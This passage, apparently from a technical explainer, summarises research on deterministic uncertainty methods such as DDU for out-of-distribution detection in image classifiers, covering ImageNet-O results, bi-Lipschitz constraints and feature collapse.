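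Results were much weaker on ImageNet-O, a set of unfamiliar photographs chosen because they fool ImageNet classifiers. DDU's AUROC was 59.4% with a ResNet-50 and 63.2% with a wide ResNet-50, compared with about 50% for softmax entropy with both.

*Training, Architecture, and Prior for Deterministic Uncertainty Methods* (2023) reports that bi-Lipschitz constraints reduced the loss of information and improved detection on simple tasks, but brought no significant gain on more complex ones. Most of the benefit came from the residual connections. Training the network to reconstruct its input from the features did not work reliably, because some features that were not needed for classification still collapsed completely.

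The constraint preserves distances between inputs, but *On the Practicality of Deterministic Epistemic Uncertainty* notes that a suitable distance is hard to choose for high-dimensional data. This may explain part of the difficulty with complex images. Shifting a photograph by a few pixels can change thousands of pixel values without changing what it shows, while a small change in one area can turn one object into another. *Latent Discriminant deterministic Uncertainty* (2022) argues that lowering the upper limit, L₂, concentrates the features more closely around their mean, which can increase the loss of information that the constraint is meant to prevent.
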